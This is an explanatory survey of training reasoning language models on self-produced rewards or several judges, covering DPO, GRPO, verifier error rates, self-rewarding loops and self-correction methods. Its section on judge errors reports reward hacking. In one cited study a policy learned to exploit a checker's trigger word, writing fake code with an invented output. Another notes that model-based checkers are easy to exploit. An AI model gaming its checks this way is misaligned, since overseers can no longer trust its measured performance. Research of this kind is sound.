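# Training reasoning models on their own rewards or on a mixture of judges

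## What counts as a teacher, and how rewards train a model

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a large body of text, then adjust its behaviour in a second phase called post-training. The main post-training method for reasoning is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable.

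The scores usually come from outside the model. People compare answers, a stronger model grades them, or a program checks them against an answer key. Each of these sources is an external teacher. A growing number of papers replace some or all of this feedback with a self-reward, a score computed from the model's own verdicts, votes or probabilities. Others spread the judging over several models. It is not yet clear how much such training can improve a model, or how much outside information it still uses.

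*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual reasons for training without teachers. Labels from people are expensive and may carry little information on tasks where the model already does better than people. A stronger model can provide the labels instead, but whoever is training the strongest model has no stronger one to use.

One forerunner of this idea, *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), trained a model on its own written reasoning, keeping only the reasoning whose final answer matched the answer key. Another, Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), had a language model pick the less harmful of two answers using a short list of written principles, so people supplied the principles but did not label answers for harmlessness.

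### From imitation to rewards

Supervised fine-tuning, the simplest kind of post-training, trains a model to reproduce good answers written by people or another model, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Good demonstrations are expensive, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that people often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one.

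Preference training uses such comparisons. In its two-stage form, developers first train a reward model, a language model whose output layer they replace with one that gives a single number. They usually assume that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability. An answer that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can determine only relative quality.

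The second stage uses the scores to train the model. Reinforcement learning calls this model the policy and treats it as a probability distribution over answers. A rollout is one complete answer sampled from the policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced the classic algorithm, PPO, which makes a rollout more probable if it scored better than expected and less probable if it scored worse. A value model, a separate network trained alongside the policy, predicts the expected score. PPO also clips its updates. Once the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one leaves a narrow band around 1 (often 0.8 to 1.2), pushing it further out does not improve the training objective.

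Clipping limits a single step, and a thousand small steps can still carry the policy a long way. For the total distance developers use a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The policy then maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

where the reference is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, and KL is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(policy probability / reference probability). An answer that the policy gives ten times as readily as the reference did costs about 2.3β. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two purposes for the penalty. It holds the policy among the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety.

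Their own method, DPO, gets rid of the separate reward model. The policy that solves the penalised problem exactly gives each answer a probability proportional to the reference probability times exp(r/β). Turn that around and r equals β × log(policy probability / reference probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two answers to the same prompt the extra term cancels. The log-ratio can therefore stand in for the reward, and training on a pair comes down to minimising

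−log σ(β × [log-ratio of the preferred answer − log-ratio of the rejected answer])

DPO needs no value model and no sampling during training, but someone or something must pick the better answer in each pair. The formula doesn't require a person to do this.

### Checkable answers and GRPO

For mathematics and code, a program can often replace the reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented post-training recipe, named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Its policy received 10 points when a checker confirmed the answer and nothing otherwise. Half of the 29,946 prompts came from two mathematics collections with answer keys, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (harder ones), and the other half contained instructions that a program can check. Training modestly improved the 8-billion-parameter model's scores, from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from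 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH. An answer key, a set of unit tests or a proof checker supplies ground truth, meaning information that settles whether an answer is right.

Most of the methods that try to drop the answer key build on a different algorithm, GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO has no value model. It samples a group of rollouts for each problem (64 in that work) and takes the group's own average as the expectation:

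advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

When the reward depends only on the final answer, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so the update strengthens or weakens good and bad reasoning steps together.

If a model produces eight rollouts for one problem, three right and five wrong, and each right one earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. Each right rollout has an advantage of 0.625/0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.375/0.484 ≈ −0.77. If the judge wrongly accepts one of the five wrong rollouts, the mean and the standard deviation both become 0.5.

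| Rollouts | Advantage, correct judge | Advantage, one wrong answer accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 right | +1.29 | +1.00 |
| 4 wrong, rejected | −0.77 | −1.00 |
| 1 wrong, accepted | −0.77 | +1.00 |

The accepted wrong answer now gets the same push as a right one. It receives a quarter of the total upward push, and each of the three right rollouts loses about a fifth of its own. If all eight rollouts had received the same reward, whether 1 or 0, every advantage would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the problem. A policy therefore cannot learn this way from a problem it never solves, or from a judge that accepts every answer or rejects every answer.

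GRPO originally kept both the clipping and the KL penalty. Some later recipes drop the penalty, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which does so to encourage exploration. Both reward answers that match a key, which leaves a policy less to exploit when it moves far from its starting point. *Tulu 3* also used programs as checkers, but found that average scores across its wider set of benchmarks usually fell as the policy moved away from the reference. There is more reason to keep the penalty when the reward is learned or self-produced.

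### How often a judge is wrong

A judge that accepts or rejects answers has a true-positive rate, the share of right answers it accepts, and a false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts. In the example, these are 3/3 and 1/5. Youden's index (J) is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which is 0.8 here.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show why the difference matters. Under GRPO the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong answers by J/s, where s is the standard deviation of the rewards. The example bears this out: the right rollouts average +1.0 and the five wrong ones −0.6, a gap of 1.6, which is 0.8/0.5. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, then on average p changes at the rate

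−η × (J/s) × p²(1 − p)²

with η the learning rate. Everything but J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. Above zero, wrong answers die out. At zero the policy drifts, and below zero wrong answers take over. On this account a noisy judge with a positive J only slows learning. At J = 0.5 training takes roughly twice as many steps and ends in the same place.

Real judges' error rates vary a good deal. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. On MATH-500, a 500-problem test set, one rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of right ones, usually because of notation or format, which gives a J of about 0.90. An LLM judge (a language model used as a checker) accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, for a J of about 0.50. Answer keys can also be wrong, a problem that *Noisy Data is Destructive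 to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes from checker errors. Such mistakes can be common. Gupta and Joshi cite a sample of database-query tasks in which 62% had annotation errors.

The theory holds up only partly in experiments. In one experiment in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, against 75.9% with clean rewards, even though J was only 0.2. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, where the formula predicts at most a delay. The kind of error also matters. In code-generation runs, clean rewards gave 20.8%. At a J of 0.3, the policy reached 16.0% with a judge that mostly rejected right answers and 14.6% with one that mostly accepted wrong answers.

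The larger problem is that the formula treats errors as random, but a policy can learn to trigger errors that follow a pattern. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models to add decimal numbers, using a checker that was perfect except that it accepted any answer containing a chosen word. Without this flaw in the checker, accuracy reached 85.6%. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to start its answers with it but still did mostly correct arithmetic, and accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the policy wrote fake code with a made-up output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. Training can end in total collapse even when the false-positive rate is very low at the start, so an error rate measured beforehand is weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports the same problem with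 real checkers. Model-based checkers were more accurate than rule-based ones on a fixed set of answers, but they were easier to exploit in training, which is a form of reward hacking.

### Recognising a right answer without being able to produce one reliably

Self-reward assumes that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Song and colleagues measure this with the generation-verification gap, which is the accuracy of a model's sampled answers after a verifier filters or reweights them, minus their accuracy before. In the running example, the policy is right 37.5% of the time. The judge accepts four answers, and three of them (75%) are right, so the gap is 37.5 percentage points. The relative gap divides this by the room left for improvement, which gives 37.5/62.5, or 60%.

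On any problem that the policy sometimes solves and sometimes fails, an accept-or-reject judge produces a positive gap exactly when its true-positive rate exceeds its false-positive rate, that is, when J is above zero. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) also allows verifiers that don't issue verdicts. It defines the gap for any rule that selects one answer from several, including a majority vote among the policy's own rollouts.

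Song and colleagues measured the gap in models that judge themselves. They sampled 128 answers per problem from models of several families, had each model check its own answers, and compared the results with the answer key. The smallest models, such as Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, showed a positive gap with almost no prompt, although they solved a fair number of problems. With the better prompts, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing power used in pre-training. A handful of rounds of self-training brought the gap close to zero and left the answers less varied. The models were from 2024 or earlier and had no post-training, so the exact thresholds are dated. The gap's decline under self-training is harder to dismiss, because it did not depend on the model's capacity. Once the gap is gone, more training on the same verdicts can only sharpen the policy, making it surer of answers it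 already favoured.

### Four questions for every case

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) sorts rewards into learned models, rules and self-reward. This is a reasonable starting point, but a self-rewarding method can still depend on people or an answer key elsewhere. Four questions reveal this dependence.

1. Who answers? Usually the policy does, but it may have started from human demonstrations or a stronger model's outputs, and somebody chose the prompts.
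2. Who judges? It may be people, a stronger model, a separate judge, or the policy itself.
3. What is rewarded? A final answer, a whole line of reasoning, agreement among rollouts and confidence are different targets, and a policy can hit one and miss the others.
4. Where does ground truth enter? An answer key, unit tests or a proof checker may set the reward directly, or do its work out of sight.

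The last question takes the most care, because an answer key can affect training even when the reward does not check answers against it directly. In *DeepSeekMath*'s comparison of training methods, GRPO took its rewards from a model whose training data came from checking whether answers were correct. A method could also leave the key out of its reward but use it to select prompts. *Reasoning Curriculum* keeps only problems on which at least one rollout matches the key and at least one does not. Such a filter helps a lot, since by Rad and colleagues' formula with a perfect judge, the policy learns more than four times as fast from a problem it gets right half the time as from one it gets right a tenth of the time.

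Labels can also influence the choice of when to stop training. *Tulu 3* tested its 8-billion-parameter model every 100 training steps and released the checkpoint with the best overall results on MATH and an instruction-following benchmark. Its reward already used labels, so this changes little about its claim. In a self-reward run, however, accuracy may rise and then fall, so picking the best checkpoint with a labelled test can determine whether the method appears to work.

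## Self-Rewarding Language Models: a model grades its own answers

The most direct way to train without an outside judge is to have the policy grade its own answers. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) described the version that most later work starts from. The paper used Llama 2 70B, which is long out of date, so the scores matter less now than how the training loop works and what went into it.

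### The loop and its seed data

The policy has to be able to answer and to grade before the loop can start, and Yuan and colleagues used human data to teach it both. They took 3,200 top-ranked answers as demonstrations from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote and ranked the answers. The collection has no written assessments, so a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations wrote the assessments. The researchers kept those whose scores put the answers in the same order as the human rankings, which left 1,630 training examples. The model's grading was therefore based on human rankings, although no person scored an answer in the later rounds.

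The judging prompt tells the model to give an answer up to five points, one each for being relevant, covering a substantial part of the question, being useful, being clear and well organised, and showing expert knowledge. None of the five explicitly requires the answer to be correct. The model writes a short justification and then the total. With this prompt, the model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs. With another five-point prompt, which offered quality levels as multiple choice, the same model agreed on 26.6%.

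Each round has five steps.

1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts in the style of the seed prompts.
2. The policy samples four answers to each prompt.
3. The policy grades every answer three times, and the average becomes the answer's score.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a DPO pair, unless they tie.
5. DPO training on these pairs produces the next policy, which takes over both jobs.

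Yuan and colleagues report three models, but only M2 and M3 were trained through self-reward, on 3,964 and 6,942 new preference pairs respectively. M1 was trained only on the seed data.

| Measure | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Pairs ranked as people ranked them | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model wrote which, and they too preferred the later models. But the average answer more than doubled in length between M1 and M3, and they concede that length may explain part of the win rate.

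The result in the second row drew attention because the judge improved without any new judging examples. But self-training added only 3.0 percentage points, compared with 13.6 from the human-filtered judging data. The loop also used outside models. Claude 2 compared successive checkpoints to decide when to stop DPO training, and Llama 2-Chat, which had been trained on more than a million human annotations, wrote the prompts.

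### Judging the judgments

The DPO pairs in this loop train the policy to answer, and any improvement in judging is a side effect. If judging doesn't improve, the policy will run out of useful feedback or learn to exploit the judge's faults. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) therefore also uses the same model as a meta-judge, which compares the model's own judgments.

The policy, which began as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, samples seven answers per prompt and writes eleven judgments of each. For the answer whose scores vary most, the meta-judge compares the judgments two at a time, in both orders. These comparisons give each judgment a chess-style rating, and the highest- and lowest-rated judgments form a DPO pair that trains the judge. Pairs of answers still train the policy to answer. The outside information is the seed model's earlier instruction training and Yuan and colleagues' judging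 examples and machine-written prompts.

The judge tended to give long answers higher scores, and answers grew longer with each round. To counter this, the researchers treated all scores near the top as equal and chose the shortest answer among them. A parameter ρ sets the width of this top band as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst scores. If the best answer scores 4.8, the worst 3.8, and ρ is 0.1, every answer that scores at least 4.7 qualifies. The rejected answer is the longest one in an equally wide band at the bottom. The meta-judge also tended to pick longer judgments, so the researchers discarded pairs in which the winning judgment was too long.

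With a meta-judge, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4% over four rounds. Self-rewarding with the same length control but no meta-judge reached 35.5%. It is less clear that better judging produced the difference. By the fourth round, GPT-4 agreed with the models' rankings of the answers they were given 64.5% of the time with the meta-judge and 64.4% without it. On pairs of answers selected because GPT-4's own preference was consistent, the meta-trained judge agreed with GPT-4 57.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

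### Mathematics, one step at a time

Yuan and colleagues found that the original scheme brought no improvement on AlpacaEval's mathematics and logical reasoning prompts, and GSM8K accuracy fell in both self-rewarded rounds. They suspected this was because the seed prompts contained few reasoning tasks. The judging prompt may also have contributed, since a solution with a wrong result can still earn most of the points if it is relevant, clear and expert-sounding.

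Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, blame giving a single score to a long solution. When they had GPT-4o judge mathematical reasoning, its agreement with people was 0.32 for scoring whole solutions and 0.88 for comparing two candidates for the next step. Part of that gap probably comes from the format, because two judges are more likely to agree by chance when choosing between two options than when giving a score. GPT-4o was also more consistent with itself when comparing steps (0.84) than when scoring whole solutions (0.72).

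Their method keeps the self-rewarding loop but grades steps. Preparing the model for it took a good deal of outside help:

- OpenAI's o1 split 28,889 existing solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection of mathematics problems, into numbered steps.
- A 72-billion-parameter model, trained on a collection of human step labels called PRM800K, picked out good and bad candidate steps during a tree search.
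- o1 compared the steps in each pair and explained its choice. The researchers kept a comparison only if o1 agreed with the step grader and gave the same verdict in both orders.

About 4,700 comparisons remained, and 500 of them formed the test set. The policy then generated and judged its own candidate steps. At each point in a solution, it sampled six candidates for the next step, compared them with one another and counted each one's wins. The candidates with the most and fewest wins formed a DPO pair, and the solution continued from the winner. If all six tied, the policy went back a step. The three rounds used 400, 800 and 1,200 questions, and the rewards did not depend on an answer key.

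| Average accuracy on six benchmarks | Base model | After preparation | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, whole answers graded | 36.1% | 51.9% | 53.1% |
| 7B, steps graded | 36.1% | 51.3% | 55.7% |
| 72B, whole answers graded | 48.6% | 57.1% | 55.8% |
| 72B, steps graded | 48.6% | 55.9% | 60.6% |

Grading steps clearly worked better than grading whole answers, but most of the improvement over the base model came before self-rewarding began. The average also gives two small competition sets, AIME 2024 with 30 problems and AMC 2023 with 40, the same weight as the large benchmarks. About four-fifths of the 72B model's gain during the three rounds came from these two sets, where it solved eight more problems. It gained one point on MATH. The 7B model's 3.8-point gain on MATH is stronger evidence of improvement.

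The model's accuracy as a judge barely changed after the preparation stage. On the 500 test comparisons, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 57.2% to 92.8% with the preparation data and was 92.2% after three rounds. The test labels are judgments on which o1 and the step grader agreed, so the policy was applying a standard it had learned from them. The policy also changed how it divided solutions into steps. The 72B model's solutions to MATH problems went from an average of 8.4 steps to 5.5, while the average step grew by more than half.

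### Is judging easier than answering?

Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision* before building a training method on it. They asked FLAN-T5 models to write a sentence containing several given words, then asked the same models whether each sentence used all the words correctly. The 780-million-parameter model wrote acceptable sentences 27% of the time and judged them correctly 42% of the time. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 39% and 54%, and the 11-billion-parameter model scored 60% and 66%.

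This comparison is weaker than it looks because a judge's accuracy and a model's accuracy measure different things. A judge that rejected every sentence from the smallest model would have been right 73% of the time, far more often than the model was. For training, the judge needs a positive J.

A second experiment gets closer to that. A model answered reasoning questions, judged each answer, and tried once more if it judged the answer to be wrong. Accuracy improved or hardly changed on ten of twelve tasks. On a task that asks for the order of three objects, it rose from 50.7% to 57.2%. If all the questions were equally hard, the expected gain would be p(1 − p)J, where p is the original accuracy. That would make J roughly 0.26, which is positive but low.

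Reinforcement learning contemplation trains the policy on questions that have no labels. A frozen copy of the original model grades each answer as correct or incorrect, for a reward of 1 or 0, and scores summaries from 1 to 10. PPO with a KL penalty then updates the policy. Because the judge is frozen, it can't drift or improve during training.

Training on the model's own verdicts raised average accuracy from 31.2% to 37.1% across twelve tasks from BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tests. This was a little under half the gain from training on the true answers, which reached 43.9%. Taking the most common of 40 sampled answers, with no training, gave 35.5%. The training figures average the last three iterations, so nobody used labels to choose when to stop. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved by 15 points on GSM8K with the same method. The largest model trained had 3 billion parameters,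 and the models had already been instruction-tuned, so human data had shaped the judge before training began.

Pang and colleagues argue that judging an answer is easier for a model than self-correction, because self-correction also requires the model to write a useful critique and fix the answer.

### What a self-judge favours

Pan and colleagues name self-preference and position bias as weaknesses of feedback from AI models. Self-preference is partly harmless when a model grades only its own answers, because every candidate comes from the same policy. If the judge adds half a point to anything the policy wrote, all the scores rise equally, and the best and worst answers stay the same. GRPO also cancels this shift by subtracting the group's average score. A uniform preference does harm when the judge accepts or rejects single answers, because it raises the false-positive rate, or when the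 policy's answers compete with those of other models. Biases that favour some of the policy's answers over others are worse, because training will amplify them.

Self-preference is also hard to measure. A strong model may favour its own answers because they are better, and a judge that cannot solve a problem will often accept wrong answers whoever wrote them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours a similarly poor answer from an equally capable model. If these rates were 40% and 37%, only the three-percentage-point difference would count as self-preference.

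In one experiment in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges gave higher marks to their own selections, but the difference was no longer significant once the analysis controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge. Telling a judge that it or another model had produced a text still changed the score, even though the text was identical.

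Familiarity is the explanation that matters most for training, because if judges reward text they would be likely to write themselves, self-reward reinforces what the policy already does. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) builds part of its theory on the extreme case, in which an answer's reward is its log-probability under the current policy. In DPO's exact solution, with the current policy as the reference, this reward makes each answer's new probability proportional to its old one raised to the power 1 + 1/β. This sharpens the policy toward answers it already favors, whether they are right or wrong. At β = 1, an answer that starts out three times as likely as its rival is nine times as likely after one round and 81 times as likely after two.

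Familiarity doesn't seem to be the only reason that judges following a written prompt favour their own outputs. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares judges' treatment of their own and other models' outputs at similar levels of perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the judge. A ratio of 1 would mean no self-preference. Among the most predictable outputs, the ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, but only 1.03 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. Familiarity therefore cannot account for the programming result, and little self-preference remained in the medical one. Self-preference on the programming test was stronger, at 1.88, when the judge recognised the output as its own. On both tests, self-preference increased with the length of the output.

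Simple precautions work better against position bias than against the other biases. Answers can be graded one at a time, so that they have no order, or compared in both orders. Judging with a second model is a less certain remedy, because *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that function similarly to them, which suggests that different judges may share errors. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries to reduce self-preference itself through the style of the answers and the data used in post-training.

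### From one round to the next

Those bias studies examine judges at a fixed point in time, but in a self-rewarding loop the judge also changes. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* offers a rare measurement of how its bias shifts from round to round. When two judgments of an answer gave different scores, the meta-judge picked the one with the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round of training. Its measured position bias rose from 44% to 68%, despite the precautions. The judge learned to give higher scores, and its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to tell good answers from better ones. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds and say that position bias hindered progress in the third.

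Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, found that repeatedly training a model on its own rewards can also make it worse. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the slightly larger Llama 3 on about 3,400 human-annotated examples and then on the models' own preferences. When they prompted models of this size to judge answers, performance fell in the first self-rewarded round. The main experiments therefore used no explicit verdicts and scored each answer by DPO's log-ratio, which measures how much more likely training has made that answer. Llama 2's average on five question-answering and mathematics benchmarks fell from 49.4% to 48.0% and then to 40.1%, while Llama 3's stayed at about 81%.

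The researchers suspected that the loop was forcing a choice between answers of nearly equal quality and then treating the choice as fact. Their remedy, consistency regularisation, asks whether the previous version of the model would have ranked the answers in the same way. Five answers make ten pairs. If the two versions agree on eight pairs and disagree on two, the consistency rate C is 0.8. Training then minimises

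C × (DPO loss on the pair) + (1 − C) × (DPO loss on the pair reversed)

At C = 1 the loss is the ordinary DPO loss, and at C = 0.5 its two terms push equally in opposite directions. The algorithm averages C over all prompts, so a lower C reduces how much the model learns from every pair in that round, although the stated aim is to learn less from doubtful pairs.

With this change, Llama 2 ended at 50.5% and Llama 3 at 83.4%. In the plain loop, successive versions of Llama 3 had ranked the same answers no more alike than chance, with a C of 0.39 and then 0.46. The change raised C to 0.92. Two versions of a model can agree and both be wrong, however, and the models still picked the better answer in at most about 70% of test pairs. An outside judge helped Llama 2 far more than consistency did. A separate reward model, helped by the benchmarks' training labels, brought it to 59.4%. *Self-Consistency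 of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) applies the idea of consistency to several reward signals inside one model.

### When the best and worst answers converge

Even with an unbiased judge, self-rewarding would become less effective as the policy improves, because the policy's worst answers improve too and the chosen and rejected answers differ less. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to score the chosen and rejected answers from four rounds of self-rewarding on Llama-3.1-8B, and found that the gap between their scores shrank ninefold.

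The effect on training follows from DPO's update, which moves the policy in the direction

β × (1 − σ(margin)) × [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)]

Here π is the policy, the margin is β times the difference between the two answers' log-ratios, and ∇ marks the change in the model's parameters that would make an answer more probable. If the two answers are close paraphrases, nearly the same change makes either of them more probable, so the terms in brackets nearly cancel. The factor in front never exceeds β, so the policy hardly changes. The labels are also less reliable when the two scores are close, because a small scoring error can reverse which answer wins. DPO uses only which answer won, so a pair scored 4.8 and 4.7 counts as much as a pair scored 5 and 1.

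The proposed remedy draws the two answers from different stages of training. The rejected answer comes from the original model whenever that model's worst answer scores lower than the current policy's worst. The chosen answer comes from a temporary "future" model, first trained on pairs with these rejected answers, whenever its best answer scores higher than the current policy's best. Two rounds of this, with about as much computation as four ordinary ones, gave a length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate of 27.9%, against 19.9% for ordinary self-rewarding. On GSM8K the difference was smaller, 56.3% against 55.0%. Most of the AlpacaEval gain came from the original model's bad answers, since using them alone for four rounds gave 25.7%.

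This loop also relied on outside judgments, since its seed data contained human-ranked answers and GPT-4o filtered the judging examples. When the researchers replaced the self-judge with AutoJ-13B, a stronger model built for evaluation, both the ordinary loop and the new one improved significantly.

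## Self-rewarding correction: a model finds and fixes its own errors in mathematics

Self-rewarding loops train a model on its own verdicts. A model can also use its verdicts while answering, by checking its first attempt and rewriting it if the check fails. Several groups have trained models to do this in mathematics, and all of them used an answer key in training.

### Why rechecking can make answers worse

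In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested what they called intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer without outside feedback. They had a model answer a question, review its answer for problems, and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on 200 GSM8K problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only about one percentage point on GSM8K, but it fell from 75.8% to 38.1% in one round on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

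Earlier papers had reported large gains. Huang and colleagues traced some of these to researchers using the answer key to stop the model once it was right, so it could never change a right answer to a wrong one. With this help, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. But each question has five options, and a model that guessed at random among the options it hadn't yet tried would have reached 87.9% in two rounds.

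Without a key, revision fixes some answers and spoils others. Let p be the accuracy of the first attempt, f the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and d the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

accuracy after revision = p + (1 − p) × f − p × d

Revision raises a model's accuracy only if f/d is greater than p/(1 − p), where p is its accuracy before revision, f is the share of wrong answers it fixes, and d is the share of right answers it spoils. A model that is right half the time needs to fix wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones. A model that is right 95.5% of the time, like GPT-4 on GSM8K, needs a fixing rate more than about 21 times its spoiling rate. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-rewarding correction for mathematical reasoning*, prompted Qwen2.5-Math-7B to correct its own answers on MATH-500. The model fixed 4% of its wrong answers and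 spoiled 24% of its right ones, so its accuracy fell from 65.4% to 51.4%.

Some newer models do better. In *ThinkTwice*, Jiao, Wen and colleagues (2026) prompted Qwen3-4B to review its solutions to AIME competition problems. With no extra training, the chance that at least one of four solutions was right rose from 29.2% to 45.3%. Some of this gain may have come from finishing incomplete solutions, since a second pass gives the model more room to write. The paper also reports that a leading model got slightly worse on AIME 2024 after a similar prompt.

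*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that a range of open-weight models could correct errors planted in their reasoning as they continued writing. Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones, because they don't come from the model's own misunderstanding of the problem.

### SCoRe: reinforcement learning over two attempts

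An obvious way to teach a model to correct itself is to fine-tune it on examples of successful corrections. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues tried several versions of this with Gemini 1.5 Flash before developing their own method, SCoRe.

| Training | MATH, first attempt | MATH, second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% |
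| Fine-tuning on the model's successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| The same, plus right answers that stayed right | 53.6% | 54.0% |
| Fine-tuning on wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% |

Kumar and colleagues give two reasons why fine-tuning achieved so little. One is distribution shift: the examples contain the original model's mistakes, but training changes which mistakes the model makes. During training, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old attempts and worse at correcting its own new ones. The other is what they call behaviour collapse, in which the model learns to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged. When they added examples of right answers that stayed right to the paired examples, the second attempt no longer fixed wrong answers or spoiled right ones.

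Reinforcement learning removes the distribution shift, because the model trains on its own latest mistakes. But it doesn't prevent the collapse, because on the training problems a model that answers correctly and then repeats its answer gets the same reward as one that makes a mistake and corrects it.

SCoRe tries to prevent this in two stages. In the first stage, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a strong KL penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. The model therefore keeps making mistakes that it can practise correcting. In the second stage both attempts earn rewards, and the second also receives a bonus:

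α × (reward of second attempt − reward of first attempt)

If a wrong answer earns 0 and a right one earns 1, the bonus is α for correcting a wrong answer, −α for changing a right answer to a wrong one, and zero otherwise. Kumar and colleagues recommend an α above 1. Over both attempts, a model therefore earns more for a wrong answer followed by a right one (1 + α) than for two right answers (2). Despite this, first-attempt accuracy on MATH rose.

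The paper reports that SCoRe improved self-correction on MATH by 15.6 percentage points. Most of that came from eliminating the original model's 11.2-point loss between attempts, and the gain from the first attempt to the second was 4.4 points. SCoRe's second attempt was 2.6 points better than the single attempt of a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which scored 61.8%. On HumanEval, a programming test, Gemini 1.0 Pro trained with SCoRe scored 52.4% on the first attempt and 64.6% on the second, although its first attempts were slightly worse than the original model's 53.7%. Training required an answer key for mathematics and unit tests for code, but the model used neither when it corrected itself on the test problems.

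### Answer, verdict, revision

A model trained with SCoRe makes a second attempt at every problem. Xiong and colleagues added an explicit verdict, so that the model stops if it judges its answer correct and revises it otherwise. One of their examples asks how many three-letter words use only the letters A to E and contain both A and B. The model first answered 38. To check this, it subtracted the 101 words that lack A or B from the 125 possible words and got 24, so it marked its first answer as wrong and changed it to 24.

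Qwen2.5-Math-7B rarely produced this sequence by itself, so the researchers built examples one part at a time. At each stage they sampled many candidates and discarded the unsuitable ones, a procedure they call sequential rejection sampling.

1. The model wrote 50 answers to each problem, and the answer key sorted them into right and wrong.
2. The model checked each answer eight times, and the researchers kept one check whose verdict agreed with the key.
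3. The researchers told the model that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and asked for a revision. They sampled eight revisions of each wrong answer and four of each right one.

They kept three kinds of sequence.

| First answer | Verdict | Revision | What the model learned to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The verdict and the revision |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The revision only |
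| Right | Correct | None | The verdict and the first answer |

The sequences in the middle row teach the model to keep a right answer even after it mistakenly judges that answer wrong, without teaching it to write such verdicts.

After fine-tuning the model on 32,000 sequences, the researchers trained it with reinforcement learning. With PPO, the model received a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the answer key and 0 otherwise. The researchers also tried DPO, using the key to decide which of two sequences was better. DPO worked less well, perhaps because only 40% to 60% of the problems gave usable pairs. On the rest, the model's answers were all correct or all incorrect.

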